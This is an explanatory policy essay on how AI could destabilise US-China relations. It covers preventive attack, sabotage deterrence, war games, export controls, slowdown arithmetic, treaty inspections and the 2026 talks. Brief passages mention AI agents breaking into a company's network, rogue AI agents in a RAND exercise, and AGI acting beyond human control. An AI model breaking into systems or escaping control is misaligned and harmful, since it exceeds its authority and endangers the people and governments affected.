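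## How AI could destabilise relations between great powers

Great powers such as the United States and China spy on one another, compete for markets and build up their armed forces without going to war, and they would do so without AI. AI destabilises their relations only if it leads to fighting that would not otherwise happen. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about how likely that is. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the volume, points out that AI would have to give leaders a new motive for using force, such as insecurity or overconfidence, and deterrence would have to fail, so that they decide an attack is worth the risk. Governments are often hostile to one another but rarely go to war, so evidence that AI makes them afraid is not enough to show that it will lead them to fight.

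### From rivalry to instability

Military power usually shifts slowly enough for rivals to adapt. When one army buys better drones, for example, its neighbours copy them or learn to jam them. AI could give one country a decisive capability before others have time to respond. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) gives the example of a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the enemy unable to retaliate with a cyberattack.

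A state may also attack because it fears falling behind in AI for good. In an ordinary race the follower works harder, but if it expects the leader to become unbeatable, it may prefer to fight or sabotage the leader while it still can. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though neither attack took place.

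To illustrate this reasoning with invented numbers, suppose that a government would lose 100 if its rival gained permanent dominance through AI. Attacking the rival's data centres would have an even chance of preventing that dominance, but the government would lose 20 either way, including from the likely retaliation. If it thinks its rival will otherwise succeed with probability q, its expected loss is 100q if it waits and 20 + 50q if it attacks. Attacking looks better once q is above 0.4. The decision depends on the government's own estimate of q, so a false rumour that raised it from 0.3 to 0.5 could be enough to start a war.

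Mueller describes three ways to discourage such an attack, each of which changes one of these numbers. Better defences reduce the attack's chance of success. If that chance were 20 per cent, attacking would never look better than waiting. A threat of heavier retaliation raises the attack's cost. If the cost were 40, the government would attack only if q were above 0.8. Reassurance lowers q or makes the rival's success look less terrible.

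In peacetime, a state that sees its position declining over months or years might launch a preventive attack. In a confrontation, the danger is a loss of crisis stability, the condition in which no state expects to gain by striking first. Between nuclear powers, this stability depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. Submarines and mobile launchers make retaliation possible because they are hard to find, but AI might find them by combining data from many sensors. A state that expected to lose its weapons might then fire them early. A report quoted in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) warned that such a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". AI can also help the side that is hiding its weapons. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette,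 2026) recommends that the US military use AI for deception.

Governments often escalate a conflict on purpose, to show resolve. Escalation is more dangerous if events move faster than leaders can follow, or if automated systems respond to each other in ways that nobody chose. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that several writers warn of such "flash wars", but argues that the literature neglects how AI might help states to bargain. Mueller doubts that wars start by accident at all and considers the historical evidence against it strong, but that evidence comes from wars in which people made the decisions.

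AI systems could also cause an incident that no government ordered. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face, the Chinese government would have had to decide whether the intrusion was a malfunction or an American attack. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, people playing senior US officials respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was responsible. RAND (2026) expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of the world, so governments may face this problem repeatedly.

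### RAND's five problems and the value of a lead

Much of this debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of important tasks. Mitre's list of the problems it raises comes from a February 2025 RAND paper written with Joel Predd:

- Wonder weapons: AGI suddenly gives whoever has it first a decisive military advantage.
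- Systemic shifts: the balance of power changes as armed forces adopt AGI, for instance because hiding becomes easier than finding.
- Empowered nonexperts: AGI helps people without training to develop very destructive weapons.
- Artificial entities: AGI acts independently on the world stage, possibly beyond human control.
- Instability: the race to build AGI leads to conflict, whether or not AGI turns out to be as powerful as governments fear.

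The list is a planning aid and does not estimate how likely each problem is. Mitre also warns that solving one problem can make another worse, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk. For example, a country would add to the instability if it rushed to build a wonder weapon before its rival.

In the RAND volume, the political scientist James Fearon argues that wonder weapons and systemic shifts are too unlikely to justify an arms race or a pre-emptive attack. He reasons that AGI would not let a country escape nuclear retaliation. Disarming a nuclear power requires an enormous number of things to go right the first time, in an operation that nobody can rehearse at full scale. The defender can use decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile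 shield would not stop a bomb smuggled in by sea. So a country with AGI still could not safely invade North Korea, let alone China.

Fearon accepts that AGI could help a country seize less vital territory, and gives the example of China disabling American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He also accepts that if AI made today's nuclear forces less secure, efforts to restore their security could themselves be dangerous. His argument gives leaders a good reason not to panic, but they might still do so. Mueller also distinguishes between what a technology can do and what leaders believe it can do.

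There is also a practical reason to doubt that AGI would bring dominance. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that a country would still have to turn AGI into wealth or military power at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes be unworkable. Mitre likewise notes that adopting a military technology well has usually mattered more than inventing it.

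### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues take the opposite view from Fearon and think AI could overturn the nuclear balance. They are mainly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that mutual threats of sabotage could prevent a race to build it:

1. A state that built and controlled a superintelligence could dominate all the others. A state that lost control of one would endanger everybody.
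2. In either case other states' survival is at risk, so they won't let a rival finish such a project.
3. They can stop it, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect.
4. A state that expects its rivals to disable its project has little to gain from racing.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that states would sabotage a rival's bid to dominate AI. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. A state would begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply with malware. It would use missiles only if these failed, and could go further by threatening targets unrelated to AI. Burying data centres could still leave a project open to hackers and disloyal staff, while making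 construction take three to five times as long and bringing the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

States have to know when a rival has gone too far in developing AI, which is much harder than counting missiles. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND volume, notes that AI progress happens in datasets, private code and computing clusters that outsiders can't easily assess. A state could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI inspectors could examine a project on site and report only whether it complied, without revealing secrets, though they call this idea speculative.

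*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also objects that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, and that situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree not to fortify their data centres. But they also want companies to protect their models against theft by terrorists and criminals, and some of that protection would also keep out foreign saboteurs.

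Secret sabotage is also a poor deterrent. If a training run fails and its developer blames faulty chips, the attack delays the project but doesn't discourage the developer from starting another. An attacker who expects to stay hidden also has little reason to fear retaliation, a point Mueller makes about attacks on AI projects generally. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of the problem, and want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge.

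*Against racing to AGI* describes deterrence as one of the promising alternatives to a race because it slows both sides, but argues that it is unlikely to stop progress permanently. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* presents a simple model of the United States and China in which both countries choose sabotage, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding wonder weapons or pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry worse, while adding risks that threaten both countries can make cooperation possible.

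### What war games have found

Nobody has seen governments respond to a rival's AGI, so researchers use role-playing exercises to explore how they might. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advise the US president. They first learn that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion trying to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks for government support, because its model has crossed a threshold that the company says amounts to AGI.

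The participants disagreed mainly because they had different beliefs about AI. Those who thought that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive measures, even if that meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. All of them had to judge whether the technical claims, including the company's, were true. Their disagreement fits the calculation above, in which a government decides whether to attack based on its estimate of its rival's prospects. But every role was American, so the exercise is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do.

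In Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, typically four teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that the game's developers concluded that the companies usually end up racing, and often promise governments safety while giving it low priority internally. Governments that think they are losing sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. However, the players know the game is about an AI race and may behave as they think they are expected to.

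In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an exercise about a Taiwan crisis, an AI agent played the adversary. The US side was trying to defend many systems but had left its logistics software undefended, and the agent corrupted the data the Americans used to schedule cargo. Such an attack could slow an American mobilisation without destroying anything, and an army that can't trust its own data may hesitate to act. Fearon suggests that this kind of doubt could make war slightly less likely if both sides had it.

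Some researchers have replaced all the human players in crisis simulations with AI models. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a tournament of simulated nuclear crises in which frontier models led fictional states. It likens how Claude managed escalation to sophisticated human behaviour, and GPT's optimism to human wishful thinking. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, also put AI players in a crisis between two nuclear-armed states and concluded that nobody knows why such players escalate. These experiments are useful for anyone who plans to let a model advise a government, but they are weaker evidence about how governments run by people behave.

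Researchers can't use any of these exercises to estimate how likely a war is. The designers choose the scenario, and people often play a game only once or twice. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a war in which both used nuclear weapons, so researchers also can't check whether their games predict one. The exercises are more useful for finding decisions that a government is unprepared to make, such as how to check a company's claim to have built AGI.

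### How developers affect the danger

What AI developers say publicly affects what governments fear. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports that Altman expected the first AGI during Donald Trump's second term. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from 2026, Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. If Chinese leaders believe this, they have reason to fear a lasting American lead. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI, but notes that the US government has little influence over this compared with companies that want to attract investment.

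Developers also know things that governments do not. Mitre sees it as a challenge that governments are not developing the technology themselves. A private company developed Claude Mythos Preview, which Amodei writes "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Officials who learn of a model's abilities only when it is released have little time to reassure other governments or fix their own weaknesses. Agreed disclosure could give them more time, and pacing could make the changes more gradual.

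It is difficult for one company alone to prevent AI from destabilising relations between great powers. A company that makes modest predictions may lose investors to a bolder one, and foreign officials will still read the bolder company's claims. If one company gives early notice of its capabilities and another does not, governments can still be surprised. This is roughly a weakest-link problem, in which the outcome depends on whoever contributes least. However, warning governments takes few resources, and a law could require it without any agreement among companies.

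The case for action by developers would be weak if they were only following state policy. Hendrycks and colleagues think voluntary pauses by industry cannot change the race because governments see AI as a route to military dominance. There is good evidence of official enthusiasm for AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

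Companies would compete for customers even if governments lost interest in AI, and the US government does little to restrain them. The Hoover Institution (2026) lists shortages of skilled workers and a public backlash among the practical limits on the AI race, but observes that regulation is not one of them in the United States. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. The idea of a race specifically to AGI therefore seems to come in large part from American companies.

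AI developers and governments probably encourage each other to compete with China. Developers cite China when they ask for support or lighter rules, and governments use developers' predictions to justify spending and export controls. The timing of Chinese decisions would help to show whether developers or governments matter more. Developers have considerable influence if Beijing increases its spending on AGI after major American model releases, and less if it does so mainly after new export controls or military programmes. Either way, developers can do more to reduce surprises and exaggerated claims about AI than to reduce the rivalry itself, which also concerns Taiwan, trade and nuclear weapons.

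### Whether a clear democratic lead would keep the peace

Amodei thinks the world would be safer with democracies clearly ahead in AI. He expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, and fears that it could make autocratic repression permanent. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and the machines that make them, deny both to adversaries, and defend one another. Other countries could join if they met its standards, and ideally all of them eventually would.

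A country's lead in AI could keep the peace in two ways. A rival with no hope of winning a war is unlikely to start one. A comfortable lead also gives the leader time to test its systems, whereas two nearly level countries are under pressure to cut corners.

A lead in AI large enough to make one country feel safe could convince its rival that the rival's own survival is at stake. Denying the rival chips makes this worse by showing that the gap is meant to last. The most dangerous period may come before the lead is secure, when the rival expects to lose but can still act to prevent it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, notes that great powers in this position have sometimes started preventive wars, and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

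Several contributors to the RAND volume doubt that either country will get so far ahead. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect no substantial gap between the major powers, and think even a temporary leader would be unsure how long its lead would last. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States build AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use. In that case, a preventive attack would be pointless, and so would much of the effort to stay ahead. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect China from an American AGI, China has less reason to attack, but the American lead also gives less protection than Amodei hopes.

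The early Cold War offers mixed evidence. The United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons until at least 1962, and it avoided a direct war with the Soviet Union. But the period also included the Berlin and Cuban missile crises, and Kreps blames its repeated crises on uncertainty about the other side's capabilities and intentions.

Better evidence would come from how China responds when America's lead in AI widens. If China bargains more and puts its forces under less strain, the lead is probably stabilising. Attempts to sabotage American data centres, or a decision to keep nuclear missiles ready to launch at the first warning of an attack, would suggest that it is destabilising. Researchers would have to compare these responses with China's reactions to other events, because a crisis over Taiwan could produce the same behaviour. It would also help to know whether Chinese leaders see American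 AI as a threat to their survival or mainly as commercial competition.

### Which measures would calm the rivalry

Reporting incidents is probably the safest place to start. If an American company's AI agents attack a foreign network, a prompt and credible explanation makes the victim's government less likely to treat the attack as deliberate. Amodei wants American companies to report serious incidents promptly, but a report sent only to the US government would not reassure the Chinese government. Governments would need to agree on how to pass such reports to each other, and the United States and China could do so in the AI talks they began in 2026.

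Kreps argues that uncertainty is a greater danger than speed, and that countries should be able to follow each other's progress through published test results and the amount of computing used. Giving notice of new capabilities calms a government that imagined something worse than the truth, but it could alarm one that had underestimated its rival, so it would work best alongside some evidence of restraint. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that if a US-led project pauses because of a catastrophic risk, the United States should tell China, ideally provide verifiable evidence of the dangerous capability, and begin work on a non-proliferation treaty.

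Kreps also assumed in 2025 that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would mean a very long period of uncertainty. Amodei now thinks that comparably powerful AI may take only another year or two of progress. This shorter estimate weakens the case for speeding up to end the uncertainty, but strengthens the case for opening communication channels between governments soon.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI, for example by having armed forces run military AI on distinctive hardware. Missiles and space rockets are a partial precedent. They looked alike in the 1960s, but by the 1970s the superpowers kept their missiles in underground silos and launched their space rockets from above ground, so observers could tell them apart. Companies might join such a cartel to gain access to government contracts,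 but it would calm the rivalry between the United States and China only if both countries took part.

An agreement among American companies alone could stabilise or destabilise relations with China. If it verifiably slowed the most capable models, it would delay the point at which China might fear falling permanently behind. Fudenberg and Koh think their results on pacing between companies might also apply to the United States and China, which would make it important for each country to see how fast the other was advancing. But if Beijing could not check the agreement, it might suspect that the companies were pooling their work for the US government. Amodei would slow down only as far as the American lead over China allowed, and he also wants stricter export controls on the chips that help maintain that lead. Chinese leaders could reasonably conclude that a slowdown was meant to make the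 lead safer for the United States, not to give it up.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, favour making the American AI industry resilient to attack over trying to win the race or slow it down. Spare capacity and backup power make sabotage less rewarding without threatening anyone, and each company can start building them before others agree to do the same.

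## Whether foreign rivals make restraint self-defeating

An agreement to slow down could fail even if every American developer kept it. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, they would build the same dangerous capabilities, perhaps only a few months later than the Americans would have. The most capable models would then belong to companies under the authority of the Chinese Communist Party, which doesn't answer to free elections or independent courts. People would be no safer from bioweapons or unemployment, and democracies would have given up their best means of defence.

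Senior American officials make this argument. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, called the American companies' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Amodei accepts part of the argument. He rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he thinks the United States has room to go more slowly.

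The objection also assumes that American developers are more accountable. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, is more skeptical. It points out that Anthropic's two limits on military use, which rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, mainly protect the American public. It also cites a press report that Anthropic sent six engineers to help the National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations. Courts and elections restrain American companies at home but offer much less protection to people in other countries.

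### How much of the lead a slowdown uses

A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's current capability. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese developers and both normally advance at the same speed. If the Americans work at half speed for eight months, they make four months' worth of progress while the Chinese make eight, and the lead shrinks to four months. The lead would disappear after sixteen months at half speed, so a shorter slowdown would reduce it without eliminating it.

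The current lead is probably shorter than eight months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on December 3. Mozilla estimates that Chinese open-weight models are four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

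The true gap could be larger or smaller. Public comparisons leave out models that companies have not released publicly, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available to only about 40 organisations in April 2026. The measured gap also depends on the test. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model scored 55 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis at its October release. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring the gap with a single set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits the models of its own period.

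The calculation above also assumes that Chinese developers would maintain their speed even if the Americans slowed down. But followers learn from leaders by reading their published methods, seeing which approaches work and training models on the outputs of the leaders' models. Suppose half of Chinese progress comes from these sources, and that this half slows in proportion to American progress. If the Americans worked at half speed, the Chinese would then work at three quarters of their usual speed. The table shows the American lead after eight months.

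| Lead at the start | Chinese progress is independent | Half of Chinese progress depends on American progress |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 3 months | China leads by 1 month | 1 month |

A slowdown that delays the leader by D months shortens its lead by D × (1 − d) months, where d is the share of the follower's progress that depends on the leader. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. Achieving both would be difficult. With an eight-month lead, a one-year delay keeps the United States ahead only if d is above one third. With a three-month lead, d has to be above three quarters. If d is too low, the United States keeps its lead only if something else also slows China down.

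It is hard to know how large d is. Moonshot is probably doing more than copying, because its model outscored several of the models it might have copied from. However, a company can also tune a model to do well on known tests. Dependence should fall as a follower closes the gap, since there is less left to copy. That would make it easier to catch up with the United States than to overtake it.

A developer that slows down also keeps its chips. Anthropic says the democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient in frontier models. If that is right, American developers could speed up again after a slowdown and regain some of the ground they had lost. Lost customers might be harder to win back. Willison notes that the Chinese model K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, so businesses would have a cheaper alternative if American models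 stopped improving. Workers at those businesses would then face much the same pressure on their jobs from Chinese models as they would have from American ones.

### Slowing the follower as well

Export controls could protect the lead by slowing China down. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for Anthropic that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. If a chip shortage held Chinese developers to three quarters of their usual speed, the right-hand column of the table would apply even if they learned nothing from American models.

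Amodei therefore wants to keep export controls in place during a slowdown. His September plan begins by placing outside evaluators in each company. Frontier companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law prevents such agreements. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei doesn't insist on this order, and thinks some steps may be much harder than others.

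The US government is already tightening the controls. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. In June it had ordered Anthropic to cut off all non-US nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both from every customer in response. Restricting access to a leader's models also limits how much a follower can learn from them.

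But export controls give China a reason to make its own chips. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence, as they try to build their own supply. He thinks they are probably many years behind. If he is wrong, the controls will stop slowing China down, and the United States will have less to bargain with. The controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new restrictions to test the improvement in relations.

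Another proposal is to lengthen the American lead first. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that this would give the United States more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. This is true only if the United States is willing to use some of the lead. If it speeds up whenever the lead is threatened, it never gains any time for safety.

Developers can also offer to show restraint only if their rivals do, as Anthropic did in June. They lose nothing if the others refuse. But each side may wait for the other to start, so it helps to begin with measures that reduce the lead very little. Shared safety tests, incident reports and warnings about dangerous users don't require anyone to train more slowly. The China objection is therefore a strong argument against a long American pause, but not against most other kinds of joint action.

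### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think no country can solve the problem by stopping alone. They expect that even if the United States and China stopped together, another country would catch up in a couple of years. They want the two countries to lead a coalition that prevents anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do so safely, which could take decades.

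The treaty would limit training by the number of floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would ban training another model with that much computation. People could keep using existing models.

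The treaty's main purpose is to prevent people from losing control of a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues add that a halt would help with misuse, geopolitical destabilisation and mass unemployment, so people who don't worry about losing control might support it too. These additional reasons are much weaker. Scher and colleagues themselves think humanity could probably survive such dangers, and they acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful capabilities and the American lead, might expose sensitive information and could create opportunities for authoritarian governments.

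Taxes and insurance would be a far less drastic response to unemployment than a halt that might last decades. For biological weapons, a halt would prevent more capable models but leave existing ones in circulation. The geopolitical reason for a halt is better, because neither rival would have to fear that the other was about to gain permanent dominance. Enforcing the halt could still cause a conflict, since coalition members might go beyond sanctions and disrupt a violator's AI project.

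Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and suggest working towards it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. Time has also passed since they wrote that their draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, and they warned that advances in AI could make it less effective.

### What inspectors could and could not detect

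The largest data centres are the easiest thing to check. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on the investor's blog Continuations, proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build, with checks modelled on those for nuclear programmes. Each country would declare its biggest data centres, which satellites can find by their power supply and heat. Inspectors would track chips and memory through the few companies that make them, visit declared sites and demand access to suspicious ones at short notice.

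The post credits nuclear inspections with more than fifty years of success. That is too generous, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, but inspections do make secret cheating harder. The larger difficulty for AI is that, from outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one serving customers.

Scher and colleagues would therefore give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, and later build tamper-resistant monitoring into them. The coalition would also have to find the chips already in use, through sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Nobody would be allowed to keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s running continuously would need roughly two to four years to perform 10²⁴ operations,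 so one small hidden cluster would at first be of little use to a cheat.

It would become more useful as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. In a little over four years at that rate, training a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take only 10²², and its developer would no longer need permission. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone brought about two years of ordinary progress.

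For this reason, the treaty would also ban research into more capable general models. Scher and colleagues think the ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But satellites can't detect a new algorithm, and a small team that tests its ideas on a few chips could easily escape notice, particularly if its government is helping to hide it.

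Automated research would make detection even harder. A company could use existing models to look for better training methods without starting a large training run. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can do much of AI development, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code by May 2026, so that time may be close.

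Slow detection is especially risky when the lead is small. If inspectors took six months to notice that China was working at full speed while the United States kept to half speed, the United States could lose three months of its lead. That loss is tolerable if the lead is eight months, but if it is three months, China could have caught up by the time anyone noticed.

### Chinese commitments and Chinese doubts

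Chinese developers have made safety promises too. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Zhipu AI joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in promising to decide what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Later that year, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments on safety testing and transparency through a national industry alliance. These promises make it harder to claim that Chinese companies ignore safety, but they don't limit how fast the companies advance or give foreign inspectors a way to check compliance.

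The Chinese preference for open weights is another obstacle, because a model cannot be recalled under any agreement once its weights are published. Moonshot began selling K3.1 Pro on October 23 and promised to publish its weights by November 4.

The Fudan researchers, writing in June, doubted both Anthropic's motives and its proposal for a conditional pause. On June 1, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Three days later it published its post on pausing, and on June 9 it released two more capable models. The researchers note that figures showing how quickly Claude speeds up research can also impress investors. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that a pause would fail, since a company can profit from a good proposal.

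Their practical objections are more serious. Companies can train models secretly in private data centres, and thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers would be outside any agreement among the leading companies. New models also arrive every few weeks or months, so the technology could change several times before governments finished negotiating. In May, the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight technology companies to use their AI on its classified networks, which foreign inspectors would be unlikely to get access to.

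Researchers at Fudan University also believe that no country is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily, and that a company's call for a pause may become a tool of geopolitical competition unless states enforce the pause. This nearly mirrors the American objection, and in an assurance game such expectations can keep both sides racing. One university's analysis is limited evidence of the Chinese government's views, but it suggests that an offer from an American company would not be enough to change those expectations.

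### What the 2026 talks settled

Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists two results on AI. The governments set up a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

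The dialogue is meant to include methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel was still vague in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. These details matter because a government that can decide for itself which incidents are serious can keep quiet about the most embarrassing ones.

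Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions human control of AI in general but no such military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the military agreement would work.

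Neither government announced any limit on the pace of AI development or any inspections of chips or data centres. Xi's public support for safety cooperation makes it harder to assume that China would refuse to slow down, but it is weak evidence that China would agree, because a follower gains when the leader holds back. An offer from either government to admit inspectors would be far more convincing evidence of its willingness to slow down.

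The two governments could use the dialogue to find out whether either would make such an offer. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Both governments could do this work without slowing AI development, and they would need it if they later decided to slow down.

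## Economic disruption: what is measured, and whether it justifies restraint

To justify slowing AI on economic grounds, one has to show more than that some people will lose their jobs. When a machine does someone's job more cheaply, the employer and its customers gain, often by more than the worker loses. Most countries accepted that trade for tractors and automatic telephone exchanges. By contrast, nobody gains from an engineered pandemic, and few people would gain from a war between the United States and China.

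### Four economic harms, and why speed matters

People use "economic disruption" for at least four things:

- Displacement: people lose work or earnings because machines take over their tasks.
- A falling labour share: wages make up a smaller part of national income.
- Concentration of wealth and power: a few owners receive most of the gains, and political influence with them.
- Financial instability: investors put too much money into AI, and a crash spreads to banks, pensions and employers.

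Unemployment, a falling labour share and concentrated wealth can occur separately. If wages rise by 5 per cent while profits double, labour's share of income falls even though workers are better off. Even with full employment, wealth could become so concentrated that the economy is stuck on what Amodei calls a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting".

Financial instability, unlike the other risks, is most likely if AI earns less than investors expected. PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026) describes growing doubts about whether the AI boom can last, in a month when American employers added 165,000 jobs. A sudden joint slowdown by developers could itself start a crash if investors concluded that the profits they expected would arrive years late.

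Speed matters most in job displacement. Suppose AI takes over the jobs of four million people, and the economy can retrain and place one million a year. If the jobs disappear steadily over four years, the economy can place people as fast as they lose work. If they disappear over two years, two million people are out of work at the end of the second year, and placing them takes another two years.

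The faster path may not produce more in the meantime, because machines do work that displaced people could still do while they wait. Spreading the change over four years would therefore reduce output only slightly. The loss would be much larger if the same AI also did things that nobody could do before, such as finding new drugs.

Institutions also adapt slowly. In its June economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) notes that many American states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems, which took months to deliver emergency extensions during the pandemic. But extra time helps workers only if there is other work. Anthropic expects that if AI became a substitute for human labour almost everywhere, retraining and job matching might not restore full employment at any realistic scale.

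### Payroll evidence on young workers

The most detailed evidence of displacement comes from payroll records held by the company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses these records to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

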